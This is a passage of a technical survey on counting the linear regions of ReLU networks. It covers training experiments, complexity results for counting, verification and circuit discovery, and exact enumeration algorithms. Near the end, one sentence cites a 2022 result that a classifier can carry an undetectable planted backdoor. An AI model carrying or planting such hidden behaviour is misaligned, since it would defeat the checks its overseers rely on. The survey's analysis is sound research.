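| Conceivable on/off patterns | 16,777,216 |
| Three layers of 8: upper bound | 50,653 |
| Three layers of 8: folding, improved in 2018 | at least 23,125 |
| Three layers of 8: folding, 2014 version | at least 9,472 |
| One layer of 24: maximum | 301 |
| Any depth, random weights: estimated average | about 288 |

Hanin and Rolnick prove that, apart from exceptional choices of weights, most activation regions have different formulas, so the number of activation regions is very similar to the number of regions of the function.

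### What training changes

Training could turn random weights into something like a folding construction. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because slopes may not stay moderate and biases may not stay spread out during training. Hanin and Rolnick therefore counted regions in networks as they trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image.

The first set of experiments counted regions along lines through the origin and a training image. Before training, there was about one region per neuron. The count fell slightly early in training, then recovered, and stayed close to the number of neurons through 20 passes over the training data. The networks reached 95% to 98% accuracy on new images. The second set counted regions on planes through the origin and two training images. With N neurons, these counts began near N²/2, dipped and recovered in the same way, and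 never grew exponentially.

They also measured the distance from 10,000 random inputs to the nearest region border. The average stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, although individual distances varied over several orders of magnitude. Two inputs much closer together than this average probably share a region, so the network is unlikely to classify them differently.

Recognizing digits might not require many regions, so Hanin and Rolnick gave networks tasks that reward having more of them. They replaced some of the MNIST labels with random ones, which forced a network of 96 neurons to memorize images individually. The count along lines rose only slightly. They also trained a network of the same size to memorize random labels for random points in a plane. It started with about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and the number rose by at most a small factor. Changing the learning rate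 or the scale of the initial weights did not make much difference.

In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) found larger changes in a similar experiment. Their network also had three layers of 32 neurons and two inputs, and they counted every region inside a fixed square. It began with about 1,151 regions. After long training on 500 randomly labelled points it had about 4,300, but with 10,000 points it ended with about 41 and failed to form a useful decision boundary. Hanin and Rolnick had also seen the growth in regions break down when the task became too hard to learn. Training can evidently change the count greatly, though the largest proportional change in these small networks was a decrease.

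Another test by Qi and colleagues suggests that ordinary training does not find the folding constructions. They trained three-layer networks to reproduce functions of one input with a known number of straight pieces. By their upper bound, a function with 16 pieces requires at least five neurons, but the smallest network that succeeded in training had 144. For functions with 24 or 32 pieces, no network size up to 192 neurons succeeded. They used only one training procedure, with three attempts per size, so better training might need fewer neurons.

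### Growth with the number of inputs

I don't think the low averages make enumeration feasible. They look manageable on lines and planes because the exponent d in Nᵈ/d! is the number of input dimensions, which is only one for a line and two for a plane. The table below uses Zaslavsky's formula for a single layer of 1,000 neurons.

| Number of inputs | Number of regions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 |
| 2 | 500,501 |
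| 3 | about 1.7 × 10⁸ |
| 10 | about 2.7 × 10²³ |
| 100 | about 7 × 10¹³⁹ |
| 784 | about 10³⁰¹ |

These are upper limits, but a layer with random weights and biases reaches them exactly. With 784 inputs, almost all of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conceivable patterns occur. A computer that had listed a billion billion regions every second since the Big Bang would have listed fewer than 10³⁶.

At this size, the average-case bound does not improve on counting the on/off patterns. With T set to 1, the expression (TN)ᵈ/d! comes to about 10⁴²¹ for 1,000 neurons and 784 inputs, which is more than the number of patterns. With fewer neurons than inputs, the theorem gives 2^N, the same as counting the patterns.

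Some of the networks in the MNIST experiments had three layers of 64 neurons. The N²/2 estimate for such a network is 18,432 regions on a plane, few enough for a computer to list. But the first layer has fewer neurons than there are pixels, so its hyperplanes cut the full input space into 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, regions before training. Later layers can only subdivide these regions, so a complete list for the network would be at least a quadrillion times longer than the list for one plane.

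Many of these regions may lie outside the range of real pixel values or contain no piece of the decision boundary. For a set of inputs that varies in only two or three directions, the counts are like those at the top of the table. For larger sets, we cannot tell from the formulas how many regions could be left out. Computing the exact count for a particular network is also hard.

### Smooth activation functions

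Networks with smooth activation functions have no flat pieces to count, so researchers need another measure of how complicated a boundary is. *Tubular Neighbourhoods of Pfaffian Sets and Applications to Neural Networks* (Lezeau and Lotz, 2026) uses the chance that a random input lies close to the boundary. This chance is larger when the boundary has many folds, because more of the input space is near it.

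Their sharpest result is for networks with n inputs, one hidden layer of w neurons and the sigmoid activation function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If a point is chosen at random around a reference point, the probability that it is more than t times closer to the boundary than to the reference point is at most a constant times wⁿ/t. The number of inputs is again the exponent, as in the region counts for one ReLU layer. The result requires first-layer weights that are ratios of whole numbers and assumes that each set of points with tied scores forms a smooth surface. The constant depends on the first-layer weights, the number of inputs and the number of classes.

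Lezeau and Lotz's general bound for sigmoid networks with any number of layers contains the factor 2^(h(h−1)/2), where h is the number of hidden neurons. With 24 neurons, this factor is about 10⁸³. This is an upper bound, so a typical boundary could be far simpler. Lezeau and Lotz do not estimate averages over random or trained weights.

Depth can still make the boundary of a smooth network exponentially complicated. Lezeau and Lotz cite a 2014 construction by Bianchini and Scarselli that has only two sigmoid neurons in each hidden layer. With ℓ hidden layers, the inputs that the network accepts form at least 2^(ℓ−1) + 1 separate areas, so 21 hidden layers, with 42 neurons in total, give more than a million areas.

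## Why counting and searching the regions is hard for any algorithm

A complete list of boundaries may be too long to write down, and even a single fact about it, such as the number of entries, may take too long to compute. Either problem can occur without the other. The ten-layer folding network has a boundary of 1,048,576 points, but a one-line calculation gives that number. Other networks output either zero everywhere or zero except at a few small bumps, and nobody knows a fast way to tell which.

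### NP-hard, #P-hard and polynomial space

Complexity theorists measure how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. For a problem about a neural network, that size is roughly the number of digits needed to write down the network's weights. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves every case in time bounded by a polynomial in the input size.

Satisfiability is the standard example of a problem that seems to lie outside P. A formula consists of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", where each variable is either true or false. The task is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices. Checking that a given choice works is quick, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds one quickly.

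NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The usual way to prove that a problem is NP-hard is a reduction, a fast algorithm that turns any formula into an instance of the problem with the same answer. For neural networks, the reduction builds a network from the formula.

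The class #P contains the counting versions of the yes/no problems in NP, such as how many choices satisfy a formula. Counting can be hard even when the yes/no question is trivial. One example is counting the ways to put an arrow on every line of a graph (a set of points with lines between some of them) so that no route along the arrows returns to its start. At least one way always exists, because we can number the points and point each arrow towards the higher number, but counting all the ways is #P-complete.

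A polynomial space bound limits an algorithm's memory rather than its running time. Because the algorithm can reuse memory, it may run for exponentially many steps.

A fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem would refute P ≠ NP, a conjecture that most researchers believe but nobody has proved.

### One hidden layer

A computer can quickly decide whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one region. For activation regions, the network has more than one if any hidden neuron has a nonzero incoming weight. For the definitions that depend only on the function, Stargalla and colleagues group the neurons that switch along the same hyperplane. Each neuron puts a kink in the function there, but the kinks may cancel. For example, neurons that compute x and −x before ReLU, with outgoing weights 1 and −1, add up to x, which has no kink. If the kinks cancel in every group, the network is a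 single affine map and has only one region.

Counting the regions of these networks is #P-hard under all six definitions of a region. The proof starts from the problem of counting the cells into which a given set of hyperplanes cuts the space, which Linial proved is #P-complete even if all the hyperplanes pass through the origin. Zaslavsky's formula doesn't solve this problem because it gives the maximum number of cells, and hyperplanes through a common point generally produce fewer.

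The reduction turns the hyperplanes into a network in three steps:

1. Find a point that lies on none of the hyperplanes. Linear programming, a standard fast method for problems with linear inequalities, can do this.
2. Give each hyperplane one neuron, with its weights signed so that the neuron is on at the chosen point.
3. Add up the outputs of all the neurons.

Each cell is now an activation region, and no two cells have the same formula. If two cells A and B had the same formula, the weights of the neurons on only in A would add up to the same total as the weights of the neurons on only in B. But at a point inside A, the first total gives a positive number and the second a negative one, so the totals cannot be equal. The number of regions therefore equals the number of cells, whichever definition of a region one uses.

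Linial's proof relates a network's regions to the ways of drawing an arrow along each edge of a graph without forming a cycle. In a triangle, for example, each corner represents an input and each edge a neuron, and the three neurons compute x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₁ − x₃. Whether a neuron is on or off sets the direction of its arrow. Two of the eight on/off patterns would form a cycle, which is impossible because it would require a chain such as x₁ > x₂ > x₃ ≥ x₁. The other six occur, one for each order of the three inputs by size. A fast way to count the regions of such networks would therefore also count the cycle-free arrow arrangements of any graph. The networks need no biases, and all their weights are 0, 1 or −1.

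Whether a fast algorithm could at least approximate the count for one hidden layer is an open question.

### Two hidden layers

With two hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether the network's function has more than one region. Wang had proved this in 2022 for networks whose depth grows with the number of inputs. Stargalla and colleagues turn a formula with n variables into a network with n inputs and two hidden layers that computes

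f(x) = max(0, ε − D(x) − V(x)), where ε = 1/(n + 1).

D(x) is the sum of each input's distance to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. V(x) is the sum of the penalties for all the clauses. In each clause, a plain variable contributes its value xᵢ and a negated one contributes 1 − xᵢ. The penalty is 1 minus the total of these contributions, or zero if that is negative.

For example, the formula (not x₁) and (x₁ or x₂) has an ε of 1/3 and penalties max(0, x₁) and max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). At (0, 1), which satisfies the formula, both penalties are zero and the network outputs 1/3. At each of the other three corners of the unit square, one penalty is 1 and the output is zero.

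For any formula, the output is likewise ε at every corner that satisfies it and zero around every corner that doesn't. Far from the corners, D alone is large enough to make the output zero. So the function is zero everywhere unless the formula has a solution.

D is needed because a network accepts fractions as inputs. The clauses "x₁ or x₂", "x₁ or not x₂", "not x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂" cannot all be true, but none of them penalizes the input (½, ½). D equals 1 at that input, which removes the false solution.

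The construction also applies to decision boundaries. Suppose a classifier accepts an input when f is above ε/2. The classifier has a decision boundary if the formula has a solution, and otherwise it rejects every input. So deciding whether a classifier with two hidden layers has any decision boundary is NP-hard.

Approximating the number of regions is also hard. Stargalla and colleagues use a third hidden layer to give every bump the same shape, with 2ⁿ regions, so a formula with k solutions produces exactly 1 + k·2ⁿ open connected regions. The count is therefore 1 if the formula has no solution and at least 2ⁿ + 1 if it has any. An estimate guaranteed to be within a factor smaller than 2ⁿ + 1 would be enough to tell whether a solution exists. With 20 inputs, that factor is about a million. Stargalla and colleagues also prove a similar result for two hidden layers, with a factor that grows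 almost as fast.

These results for two and three hidden layers apply to the four definitions based on the function the network computes. But deciding whether a network has more than one activation region is trivial at any depth.

The bumps also show how hard it is to check whether two networks always give the same output. They do so exactly when their difference, which is itself a network, is zero everywhere. Stargalla and colleagues prove that this check takes polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer and is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers greater than one.

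### Counting with little memory

An algorithm can count activation regions in polynomial space. It goes through the on/off patterns one at a time, uses linear programming to check whether any input produces the pattern, adds one to a counter if so, and then discards the pattern. For 1,000 neurons, the counter needs only about 1,001 binary digits, but the algorithm has to check 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns.

The same method works if one ignores regions without volume. It must change if a region means all the inputs that share a formula, connected or not, because a small memory cannot hold the formulas already counted. Stargalla and colleagues instead go through every formula that might occur and search the patterns for each one. They do not know whether even an exponential-time algorithm exists for convex regions.

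### Checking one property

Someone who cares about a single property may not need a count. Verification means proving that a stated property holds for every input in a given set, such as that no photograph in the set gets the answer "dog". This amounts to showing that no allowed input produces a forbidden output. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Their idea was to build logic gates out of neurons:

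- "Not x" is 1 − x.
- "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" is 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃). This equals 1 if at least one input is 1, however many there are.
- "And" adds up the clauses. The sum equals the number of clauses only if all of them are true.

If the inputs are 0 or 1, the final sum can reach the number of clauses exactly when the formula has a solution.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) points out gaps in the original proof, one of which concerns fractional inputs. Katz and colleagues had added neurons meant to exclude inputs that are not close to 0 or 1. The neurons computed max(0, δ − x) + max(0, x − 1 + δ) for a small number δ, and the result had to lie between 0 and δ. Every input between 0 and 1 meets this condition. For example, with δ = 0.1, the input 0.2 gives zero. Sälzer and Lange instead use max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½), which for inputs between 0 and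 1 equals ½ only at 0 and 1.

The other gap is that Katz and colleagues proposed the input itself as the certificate but did not show that some suitable input has reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern instead. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is affine, and linear programming either finds a suitable input or proves that none exists. The search for a forbidden output is therefore, in effect, a search through the activation regions.

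With these corrections the claim holds, and Sälzer and Lange strengthen it by showing that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They also show that, for deeper networks, it stays NP-hard when the weights and biases take only three values: one negative, zero and one positive. They consider these conditions easy to meet in practice.

### Few inputs

The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so networks with few inputs might be easy to check. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) considers a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons. It shows how to list every region with nonzero volume in about n^(hd) steps, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the network. Linear programming on each region then checks whether the network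 has a given property.

For fixed d and h, this running time is polynomial in n, but the exponent rises quickly as d and h grow. For a network with ten inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, n^(hd) is 10²⁰. A better algorithm would limit the rapid growth to a factor that depends only on d. If it took 2ᵈn² steps, for instance, the same network would need about ten million steps. Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable.

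Froese and colleagues prove that verification is not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs, d, under standard assumptions. A stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, holds that satisfiability with three variables per clause takes time exponential in the number of variables. They also show that if this conjecture is true, the exponent in the running time of verification must grow in proportion to d, so no algorithm can do much better than listing every region in the worst case.

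The proof translates a problem about graphs into the question of whether a network's output ever exceeds a given value. The graph problem is to decide whether one can choose a person from each of k groups so that all those chosen know each other. The network has one input per group, and each person has a number from a sequence that starts 1, 2, 4, 8. No two pairs of numbers in the sequence have the same sum, so the sum of two inputs identifies a pair of people. The network's maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if such a selection exists, and at least 1 lower if not. Known limits on how fast one can solve the graph problem therefore also apply to the question about the network.

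Depth alone also makes the problem hard. Deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even with a single input, if the number of layers is unlimited.

Some questions are easier. For a network with one hidden layer, deciding whether two different inputs ever give the same output is fixed-parameter tractable in the input dimension. Froese and colleagues show that this advantage disappears with a second hidden layer.

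### Circuits inside a network

Researchers often try to explain a network's behavior by finding a circuit, a small part of the network that produces that behavior. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, call a circuit sufficient if it gives the same output as the full network with all other neurons removed. A circuit that is sufficient for every input has the same decision boundary as the full network, so a small one would be a shorter description of that boundary.

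Finding a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete for a single input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for all inputs. One can check a proposed circuit for a single input by running it once, but checking it for all inputs involves searching the input space. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow, the circuit may be somewhat larger than the smallest one, or the algorithm may occasionally be wrong. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output for one input is also NP-complete.

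Some more modest searches take polynomial time. Two examples are finding neurons that respond strongly to every input in one set and weakly to every input in another, and finding a sufficient circuit with at least one essential neuron. An algorithm can find such a circuit by removing neurons one by one until the output changes, then restoring the last one removed. That neuron is essential, but many of the others left in the circuit may be unnecessary.

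Adolfi and colleagues note that a widely used automated method from 2023 works in much the same way, removing components whose absence has little effect. They think this helps explain why circuits found by such methods often contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

### Do trained networks resemble the worst cases?

The networks in these proofs are built to encode formulas and graphs, and they differ from networks trained for practical tasks such as recognising photographs. NP-hardness means that, if P ≠ NP, no algorithm is fast on every possible network, but one could still be fast on all the networks people use.

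Experience with satisfiability gives this hope some support, since programs that solve it often work well despite its NP-completeness. Similarly, Katz and colleagues' verification program proved properties of aircraft-control networks with 300 neurons each. It could ignore many of the neurons, which reduced the search by a factor of ten or more. Stargalla and colleagues suggest that counting might also be faster for trained networks, which seem to have fewer regions than their size allows.

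Regions can be hard to count even when there are few of them. Counting is #P-hard for the bump networks, which can have few regions for their size. The hardness results also hold under severe restrictions on depth, weights and the number of inputs, so a simple limit on architecture is unlikely to remove the difficulty. But the results don't show that training produces hard networks, since a trained network could meet all these restrictions and still be easy to analyse.

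Adolfi and colleagues go further and say that the available evidence suggests trained networks don't have a structure that makes circuits easy to find. They point to experiments in which different search methods disagree or return circuits that don't behave like the full network. That evidence is fairly weak, because a poor search method would give the same results on an easy problem.

Someone can also make a network hard to analyse on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a classifier can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient test reveals.

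Even Hanin and Rolnick's small digit classifiers, with random weights, have far too many activation regions to list, so the length of the list is a problem outside the worst case too. If trained networks turn out to be easier than the worst case, that will help with questions that can be answered without listing the regions.

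## Small networks whose regions have all been listed

Researchers have listed every activation region of several small trained networks, including image classifiers with 30 hidden neurons. Those classifiers have more than a hundred million regions.

The algorithms that produce these lists use linear programming to check which on/off patterns occur. Checking every pattern becomes too slow as the network grows, so two families of algorithm skip most of the patterns that never occur. One divides the input space layer by layer, and the other moves from each region to its neighbours.

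### Layer by layer

Drammis, Berwick and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions*, set out the layered method in general form:

1. List the regions into which the first layer's hyperplanes cut the allowed inputs, such as all images with pixel values between 0 and 1.
2. Take one of these regions. Every first-layer neuron has a fixed state there, so each second-layer neuron switches along a single hyperplane.
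3. List the pieces into which those hyperplanes cut the region. Some hyperplanes miss it altogether.
4. Do the same for every other region, and then for every later layer.

Within a layer, the algorithm can add the neurons one at a time, keeping one point in each piece. That point lies on one side of the new neuron's hyperplane, so the algorithm only needs to solve a linear program to look for a point in the piece on the other side. If there is one, the hyperplane splits the piece in two. Otherwise the piece stays whole, and the new neuron has the same state throughout it.

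In the six-neuron network, neuron 1 splits the plane at x = 0 and neuron 2 splits both halves at y = 0. Neuron 3 switches along the same line as neuron 2, so it splits nothing. Neuron 4 computes y − x where x and y are both positive, so it splits that quadrant along the diagonal, but its sum never changes sign in the other three quadrants. Neurons 5 and 6 split nothing, leaving five regions with area. The algorithm tests each neuron once in every piece that exists when it adds that neuron, which takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 21 tests. Checking every pattern would take 64.

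Adding a neuron never reduces the number of pieces, so the number of tests is at most the number of neurons times the final number of regions. The running time therefore depends mainly on how many regions the network actually has.

When the first layer has no more neurons than the network has inputs, nearly all of its patterns usually occur. In that case, Drammis and colleagues test every pattern, because few of the tests are wasted. They give only a sketch of the method for first layers with more neurons than inputs.

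### One border at a time

Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, use the neighbour-by-neighbour method:

1. Run the network on any input and record the activation pattern.
2. Write down the inequalities for that pattern's region. Loosen one of them slightly, and use a linear program to check whether the region grows.
3. If it does, that neuron's border is one of the region's sides. Flip the neuron's state to get the pattern of the region across the border.
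4. Put every new pattern in a queue and repeat until the queue is empty.

This takes one linear program per neuron per region. The algorithm must also store every pattern it has found to avoid revisiting regions. Reverse search, an older method, avoids this storage by giving each region a single "parent" among its neighbours and following only those links. Drammis and colleagues report that adding hyperplanes one at a time is usually faster in practice.

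Gaines and Bi assume that crossing a border flips one neuron, which is true for random weights with probability one. The six-neuron network violates this assumption because several of its neurons switch together along the horizontal axis. Loosening one inequality there has no effect while the others still hold. A search that starts at (2, 3) would therefore find the three regions above the axis and miss the two below it, while the layered method finds all five.

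Stargalla and colleagues list three earlier algorithms that move from one region to a neighbouring one, and others that use recursion, integer programming or a branch of algebra called tropical geometry.

Finding the decision boundaries from a list of regions requires solving another linear program for each region and each pair of classes, or 105 per region with 15 classes. The studies below list only the regions, because they examine how networks divide the input space.

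### Counting with an integer program

*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) uses optimisation software for the whole search. It describes the network as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

Each neuron gets a variable z that must be 0 or 1, and two variables h and g that cannot be negative. The constraints are:

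- The neuron's weighted sum equals h − g.
- h is at most M × z.
- g is at most M × (1 − z).

M is at least as large as the sum's largest possible absolute value. If z is 1, then g must be zero, so h equals the sum and the sum cannot be negative. If z is 0, then h must be zero and the sum cannot be positive. The constraints therefore force h to equal the neuron's output, and z indicates whether the neuron is on. For example, if the sum is x − 0.5 and x is 0.8, then z cannot be 0, because g would have to be −0.3 and g cannot be negative.

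Each combination of z values that satisfies all the constraints is a pattern that occurs. If a neuron's sum is exactly zero, its z can take either value, which could lead to double counting. Serra and colleagues therefore have the solver maximise the smallest output of any neuron that is on, and count only solutions where this output is positive. After finding one solution, the solver continues through the same search tree to collect the rest.

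They applied this to networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each network had 22 neurons split between two hidden layers. They trained ten networks for each possible split, from 1 and 21 to 21 and 1, and counted all the regions for pixel values between 0 and 1.

The division matters because of the bottleneck effect, by which a narrow first layer limits what the second can do. Serra and colleagues' formula for the maximum number of regions shows how much. When there are more inputs than neurons, it reduces to

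C(22,0) + C(22,1) + … + C(22,n₁),

where n₁ is the width of the first layer. The table gives this maximum for some of the divisions, along with the median time the solver took to count the regions, relative to the fastest division.

| First layer | Second layer | Maximum number of regions | Relative run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 23 | 1 |
| 4 | 18 | 9,109 | 75 |
| 8 | 14 | 600,370 | 8,500 |
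| 11 | 11 | 2,449,868 | 62,000 |
| 19 | 3 | 4,194,050 | 450,000 |
| 21 | 1 | 4,194,303 | 70,000 |

Serra and colleagues plot the average, smallest and largest count for each division of the hidden neurons between layers. The counts for the trained networks followed the same lopsided pattern as the maximum, so moving neurons from the first layer to the second had a different effect from moving them the other way. Although every network had the same number of hidden neurons, the slowest division took about 450,000 times as long to count as the fastest on a machine with 40 processors.

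Among networks with at least four neurons in each hidden layer, those with more regions tended to make fewer errors on both training and test images. When one layer was narrower, a network could have many regions and still classify badly. Serra and colleagues suggest that the narrow layer loses information that more regions cannot make up for.

### Estimating the length of the list

*Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (Serra and Ramalingam, 2018) calls full enumeration prohibitive and estimates the number of regions instead. The method adds random conditions to the integer program, such as "exactly one of neurons 3 and 8 is on". Each condition removes roughly half of the remaining activation patterns. If some pattern usually survives ten such conditions, the network probably has at least several hundred regions.

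They tested the method on the same 22-neuron networks, where they could compare its results with the exact counts. Their lower bounds, which hold with a probability of at least 95%, were of similar orders of magnitude to the exact counts. For networks with many regions, the bounds were also orders of magnitude faster to compute than the exact counts. Using conditions on more neurons at a time gave better bounds but took longer.

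They also improved the upper bound by looking for neurons that never switch within the allowed pixel range, since such neurons cannot divide a region. This closed 98% of the gap between the old bound and the true count when the first layer had 21 neurons and the second had one, but almost none of it when the layers had similar widths.

An estimate like this is enough to compare two networks, or to find out in advance whether a full enumeration is practical. It does not list the regions, so it cannot be used to locate the decision boundary.

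### More than a hundred million regions

Drammis and colleagues divided the work among 99 computer processes. Their networks classified images from 15 classes of Extended MNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. Each network had two hidden layers of equal width (11, 13 or 15 neurons) and took images of 14 × 14, 21 × 21 or 28 × 28 pixels. They trained three networks for each combination of width and image size, or 27 in all.

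A central process created one task for each on/off pattern of the first layer. Each worker took a task and checked whether the pattern occurred for any allowed image. If it did, the worker listed all the second-layer regions inside that pattern's region. The tasks were independent, so the workers never had to compare results. On the smallest networks, 99 workers were about a hundred times as fast as one.

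The run time was proportional to the number of regions. Adding two neurons to each layer multiplied both by about ten, while using larger images had a smaller effect. The largest networks had more than a hundred million regions. Drammis and colleagues believed that nobody had enumerated the regions of networks this large before.

By Serra and colleagues' formula, two layers of 15 neurons can produce at most about 614 million regions, and the largest trained networks had at least a sixth of that. The maximum grows about 16-fold for every two neurons added per layer, a little faster than the counts did. These high counts confirm that, in trained networks, the low counts on lines and planes do not carry over to the full input space.

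For one network with layers of 15 neurons, Drammis and colleagues report an average of 43 seconds per task. The enumeration had 2¹⁵ = 32,768 tasks, so it took about 16 days of computing in total, or four hours if 99 workers shared it evenly.

If the number of regions keeps growing tenfold for every four neurons added, from 10⁸ at 30 neurons, a network with 130 neurons would have about 10³³ regions. At the same speed, the 99 workers would need more than 10²¹ years to list them. This extrapolates a trend from three network sizes far beyond the data, and the real growth could be slower. But if nearly all the patterns of the network's 65-neuron first layer occur, that layer alone produces about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ regions.

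### Why some regions split more than others

The time per task varied widely, with a standard deviation of 30 seconds. Drammis and colleagues had expected the tasks to take about the same time. They traced the variation to the number of first-layer neurons that are on in each region.

Because of the bottleneck effect, the 15 neurons of the second layer can cut a region into at most 16 pieces if only one first-layer neuron is on, 121 if two are on, and 32,768 if all 15 are on. The enumeration of a trained network confirmed that the second layer made more pieces, and the task took longer, when more first-layer neurons were on.

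This also means the regions are spread very unevenly. Choosing first-layer patterns at random would poorly represent where most of the regions are, unless one corrected for how many regions the second layer creates within each pattern.

### Twenty-four neurons in one, two or three layers

Drammis and colleagues also trained networks with 24 hidden neurons on 28 × 28 images, arranging the neurons in one layer of 24, two layers of 12 or three layers of eight. Accuracy rose with the number of regions, as it had in their other networks, but fell with depth.

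The folding constructions, in which depth multiplies regions, favour deep networks when there are few inputs. With 784 inputs, Serra and colleagues' formula reverses the order:

| Arrangement of 24 neurons | Maximum number of regions with 784 inputs |
|---|---|
| One layer of 24 | 16,777,216 |
| Two layers of 12 | 9,740,686 |
| Three layers of 8 | 5,900,722 |

Serra and colleagues prove that putting the neurons in a single layer allows more regions than spreading them over several layers whenever there are at least as many inputs as neurons. With that many inputs, a single layer can produce every on/off pattern, while the bottleneck effect prevents a deep network from doing so.

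The link between the number of regions and accuracy is less certain. In the comparison of different widths, the networks with more regions also had more neurons and weights, either of which could explain their accuracy. All the networks in the 24-neuron comparison have the same number of neurons, but the deeper ones have narrower layers. With three layers of eight, all the information the network uses to tell 15 characters apart must pass through eight numbers. This might be why the deeper networks did worse, regardless of how many regions they had.

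### Five inputs and four layers

With few inputs, one can list all the regions of networks with more neurons. Gaines and Bi did this for networks trained to separate three clusters of random points. Their largest complete lists came from networks with five inputs and four layers of 16 neurons. These networks had 64 neurons but averaged only about five million regions, fewer than the 30-neuron image classifiers.

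| Layers of 16 neurons, five inputs | Average number of regions | Average number of neighbours per region | Most crossings between two regions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,885 | 9.02 | 23 |
| 2 | 269,000 | 9.61 | 43 |
| 3 | 1,780,000 | 9.78 | 57 |
| 4 | 5,030,000 | 9.80 | 71 |

Gaines and Bi prove that regions have, on average, at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs, whatever the network's width or depth. With five inputs the limit is ten, and the averages in the table approach it. Each neighbour corresponds to one side, so the typical region has a simple shape, and the lists are long only because there are so many regions.

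The distances between regions are also short. The largest networks have five million regions, but one can get from any region to any other by crossing about 71 borders. A second theorem gives an upper limit on this distance that depends on the network's width and depth but not on the number of inputs. For four layers of 16 neurons, the limit is 17⁴ = 83,521, far above the estimate. Short distances do not make the enumeration faster, because the search still has to visit every region.

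The row for one layer provides a check on the algorithm. Zaslavsky's formula gives 6,885 regions for 16 hyperplanes in general position in five dimensions. Gaines and Bi report an average of 6,884.87, so at least one of their searches missed a region. Rounding errors are a likely cause. Gaines and Bi mention that limited numerical precision can make the linear programs give wrong results, and they loosen the inequalities partly to reduce such errors. One missing region in thousands hardly affects the average, but it would matter to someone trying to prove that a network never gives a forbidden answer.

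They also tried networks trained on real data:

- **Handwritten digits:** they listed all regions for the last three layers, of eight neurons each, treating the five numbers that enter those layers as the input.
- **CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs:** they took the last two layers, of 64 neurons each, with ten numbers as input. They stopped after eight million regions.
- **California house prices:** they took the whole network, which has eight inputs and 128 neurons. They again stopped after eight million.

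For the photographs, Zaslavsky's formula implies that the 64 hyperplanes of the first of those two layers alone cut the ten-dimensional space into about 184 billion regions, if they are in general position. Eight million regions are less than 1 in 20,000 of that total, so nearly all were left.

Even the complete list for handwritten digits covers only the last layers of the classifier. It describes how those layers divide the space of the five numbers they receive. One would still have to work out which five numbers the earlier layers produce for each image.

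In all three networks, regions that contained training data tended to have more neighbours than average. Gaines and Bi cannot yet fully explain this. For the photograph and house-price networks, they compared regions found by spreading outward from one starting point, plus any others that contained sampled training data. Those regions may not be typical of the whole network.

### Decision diagrams for binary networks

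The methods described so far list every region separately. If the inputs and the neurons' outputs can only be 0 or 1, another exact method merges cases that lead to the same answer. It turns the network into a decision diagram, the kind of flowchart that Shih, Choi and Darwiche used for their admissions classifier.

A binary neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. We can turn one into a diagram by reading its inputs in a fixed order and keeping a running total. For example, neuron A outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is at least 2. After two inputs, the total is 0, 1 or 2. If it is 0, the neuron will output 0, and if it is 2, the neuron will output 1. If it is 1, the output equals x₃. The partial inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give a total of 1, so they can share a test of x₃. The diagram has four tests, while a full tree would have seven.

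This merging makes the diagram much smaller when the weights are small whole numbers. For example, if a neuron has 256 inputs, enough for a 16 × 16 black-and-white image, and each weight is 1 or −1, the running total after i inputs has at most i + 1 possible values. The diagram therefore needs at most 1 + 2 + … + 256 = 32,896 tests, although there are about 10⁷⁷ possible images.

A diagram for a network must track all of its neurons together. For example, a network could combine A with a neuron B that outputs 1 if x₁ − x₂ + x₃ is at least 2, and accept an input when A is on and B is off. The partial inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) still give the same total for A, but their totals for B are 1 and −1, so they can no longer share a test. After (1, 0) the network always rejects, because x₃ = 1 turns on both neurons and x₃ = 0 turns on neither. After (0, 1) it accepts if x₃ is 1. Checking the remaining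 cases shows that the network accepts exactly when x₂ is 1 and at least one of x₁ and x₃ is 1.

A program can use the diagram to count the accepted inputs or find the fewest changes that would reverse a decision. Both calculations run from the bottom of the diagram up and work for any free binary decision diagram. Here the network accepts three of the eight inputs, and changing one value is enough to reverse the decision for (0, 1, 1).

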